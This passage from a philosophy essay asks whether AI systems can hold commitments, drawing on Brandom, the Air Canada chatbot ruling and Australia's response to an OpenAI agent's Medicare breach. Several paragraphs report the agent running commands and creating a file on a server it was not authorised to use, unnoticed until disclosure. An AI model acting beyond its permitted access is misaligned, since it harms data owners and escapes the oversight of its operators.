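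The agent's state of mind is harder to ignore in criminal law, because offences such as unauthorised access to data usually require intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says an AI agent has no legal personality and so "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie thinks would be very difficult if the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

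In November the government announced that it would require AI companies to report breaches. Companies had previously decided for themselves whether to report them, as OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged in parliament, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under this wording, only the company could be guilty, even though the harmful conduct is attributed to the model.

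Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Dennett used the same excuse, about a gun, to illustrate which beliefs we attribute to people. If the offence becomes law in this form, a prosecutor could ask what precautions the company took without first establishing what the agent wanted, or what anyone at the company knew about it.

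In both cases, people treated the company as having the obligation. A tribunal imposed it on Air Canada against the airline's will. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have told the Australian government sooner, although it apparently had no legal duty to. Nobody asked the chatbot or the agent to justify itself. The companies responded as they would with equipment. Air Canada planned to update its chatbot, and OpenAI added monitoring to its training runs.

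### Speaking through a chatbot

When a press officer reads out a company's statement, the company makes the claim, even if the press officer doesn't believe it. This is a proxy assertion. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that people can similarly use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf.

That fits Rivers's decision, since he treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's own statement. But somebody normally approves what a press officer reads out. An employee may also have written the chatbot's answer in advance, since the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its system worked. A language model might give an answer that nobody had approved or even thought of.

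Brandom's account can deal with this. His eighteenth-century recruit enlisted by taking a coin, whether or not he knew what it meant. Similarly, a company that offers customers a chatbot to answer their questions entitles them to treat the chatbot's answers as the company's, including answers the company would not have approved. Moffatt could therefore have recorded Air Canada as committed to two incompatible claims, one from the chatbot and one from the linked page, and entitled to neither. Rivers made a related point when he observed that the airline hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

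Not everything an AI system says or does counts as the company speaking. A customer who talked the chatbot into offering him a flight to Tokyo for one dollar could hardly claim he believed the offer came from the airline. The Medicare agent wasn't speaking for OpenAI when it created a file on someone else's server. OpenAI is responsible for that more in the way a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, even though the dog didn't bite anyone on her behalf.

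Butlin and Viebahn argue that a chatbot can make assertions of its own only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people who deal with it can sanction it. They think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model further trained for accuracy may meet it but still fails the second. They base the second requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

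Who answers for the chatbot's advice depends largely on what counts as a sanction. The tribunal's order cost Air Canada money but imposed no penalty on the chatbot. When a bee made a forbidden visit, Haugeland attributed the visit to the bee's hive, because the punishment changes the hive. By that reasoning, the bad advice was the airline's, because the airline had a reason to do better and could change the chatbot.

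Brandom also allows milder penalties, such as no longer believing what someone says. Passengers could stop believing a chatbot, but that alone wouldn't penalize it, just as people don't penalize a slow clock when they stop believing it. To be a penalty, their distrust would have to matter to the chatbot, for instance by giving it a reason to check its answers. A chatbot with no record of its earlier conversations couldn't respond this way, but one that kept notes on its users might. Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement therefore seems to exclude some designs more clearly than others.

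### A breach nobody noticed

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and argues that only the human side of an exchange with a language model has any normative role. On this view, only people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable, and the practical standing of an output depends entirely on what people do with it.

The airline case fits this description well. The chatbot's sentence mattered because Moffatt relied on it, the airline refused to act on it and Rivers ruled on the consequences. The Medicare case fits less well. The agent's commands took effect on the server before anyone had read them, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. It would still have been a breach, because the rules about who may use the server, though made by people, applied to what the agent did whether or not anyone noticed.

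Fenoglio also argues that to have commitments, an AI system would have to occupy a position in a practice whose members assess one another. Others would have to be able to challenge and sanction the system, and it would have to bear the consequences. He calls this criterion "not behavioral but positional". No test of a model's abilities could show that it meets the criterion, just as no test of someone's legal knowledge could show that she is a judge.

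He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. This concedes more than he suggests, because he says the asymmetry isn't a contingent feature of current technology. If people could end it by changing their institutions, it would still be contingent on those institutions. His argument is a good reason not to infer commitments from a model's skill at describing itself, but it doesn't show whether people could give a model commitments by treating it differently.

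### Marriage and arithmetic

Brandom holds that people's attitudes create normative statuses. His view may imply that a chatbot would have commitments if enough people held it to what it said, depending on what kind of status a commitment is.

Brandom contrasts two kinds of social norm. Two people are married if their community treats them as married, so the whole community can't be wrong about it. But everyone can be wrong about conceptual norms, which determine what follows from a claim and whether someone has used a word correctly.

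The Moffatt decision contains an example of each. The two fares, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers gives the total as $1,630.36. He makes another $10 error when he adds up what the outward flight should have cost. Both errors favour the airline, and without them his own method gives damages of $670.88. The order still made $650.88 the amount Air Canada owed in damages, because a tribunal has the authority to settle that. But its authority doesn't extend to arithmetic, so the sums would still have been wrong even if everyone who read the decision had accepted them.

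Legal liability is like marriage in this respect. A parliament could make an AI system a legal person, with an insurance fund to pay claims against it, and the system would then owe whatever the courts said it owed. Companies are already legal persons, and under maritime law a claimant can sue a ship. Hattie remarks that an agent has no legal personality, but legislation could change that. Even then, the system might owe money only in the way a ship does, without being committed to any claim about bereavement fares.

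Being committed to a claim seems to take more than other people agreeing that you are. Villagers might treat an old oak as a forecaster, taking a certain rustling to mean rain and beating the trunk if the day stays dry. When someone challenges a forecast, a priest listens to the leaves and announces the oak's defence. The villagers can make the oak sacred by treating it as sacred, but they can't make it answerable for forecasts that way. The priest supplies all of the oak's supposed replies, so if anyone is committed to the claim that it will rain, it is the priest.

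This reason for excluding the oak doesn't exclude language models. When Muhammad challenged Claude about AI companions, nobody had to invent Claude's answer. The answer may not have been a genuine defence, but it could be assessed. Treating a system as committed also makes more sense if the treatment can change it. Parents tell a toddler that she said she would share her toys well before she fully understands what a promise is, partly because this teaches her. Treating her as committed helps to produce the abilities that a commitment requires, rather than replacing them.

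Someone can have the status even if others refuse to recognise it. Before the Married Women's Property Act of 1882, English common law generally didn't let a wife make contracts in her own name. If she told a neighbour that she would pay him on Friday, the law didn't hold her to it, but she had still made a promise. Anyone who inferred from the law that she couldn't make one was wrong. A society that decided never to hold AI systems to anything could be wrong in the same way, if some system had the necessary abilities and others already relied on its word.

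### Whether the system must hold others to account

An owner scolds her dog for sleeping on the sofa, and the dog learns to stay off it. When she sits in the dog's basket, the dog doesn't complain. By scolding the dog, she treats it as having done wrong, but few people would say it had broken a promise.

In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom explains why the relationship must run both ways, using the example of someone who wants to be a good chess player. She can choose whose judgement counts by treating some players as good and others as mediocre, but whether she qualifies then depends on whether the players she treats as good also treat her as good. The status therefore requires both her attitude toward them and theirs toward her. A system that couldn't treat anyone else as right or wrong, or as having authority, couldn't have the attitude toward others that such a status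 requires.

Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had been a modern language model with access to the airline's emails, and it had objected when the airline refused the refund. It might have written that it had told Moffatt the money would be available, and that the airline had let the answer stand. The chatbot could easily produce such a message, but it would be harder to show that it was treating the refusal as wrong and not just continuing the correspondence in a plausible way. The airline's staff would also have to think they owed it a reply, and at present they could delete the message or the chatbot.

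Requiring that others actually reply would be too strict. A prisoner whose guards ignore all his complaints can still make a promise to one of them and break it, because he is able to object and they ought to listen. Whether an AI system is able to object depends on the system and can be investigated, but whether others ought to listen to it is a normative question, so neither a study of the system nor a survey of how people treat it could settle the matter alone.

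Air Canada would have been no better off if its chatbot had met both conditions. An employee can make commitments and hold others to theirs. If she gives a customer false information over the telephone, she may well have to answer for her carelessness, but the airline would still have to pay the customer.
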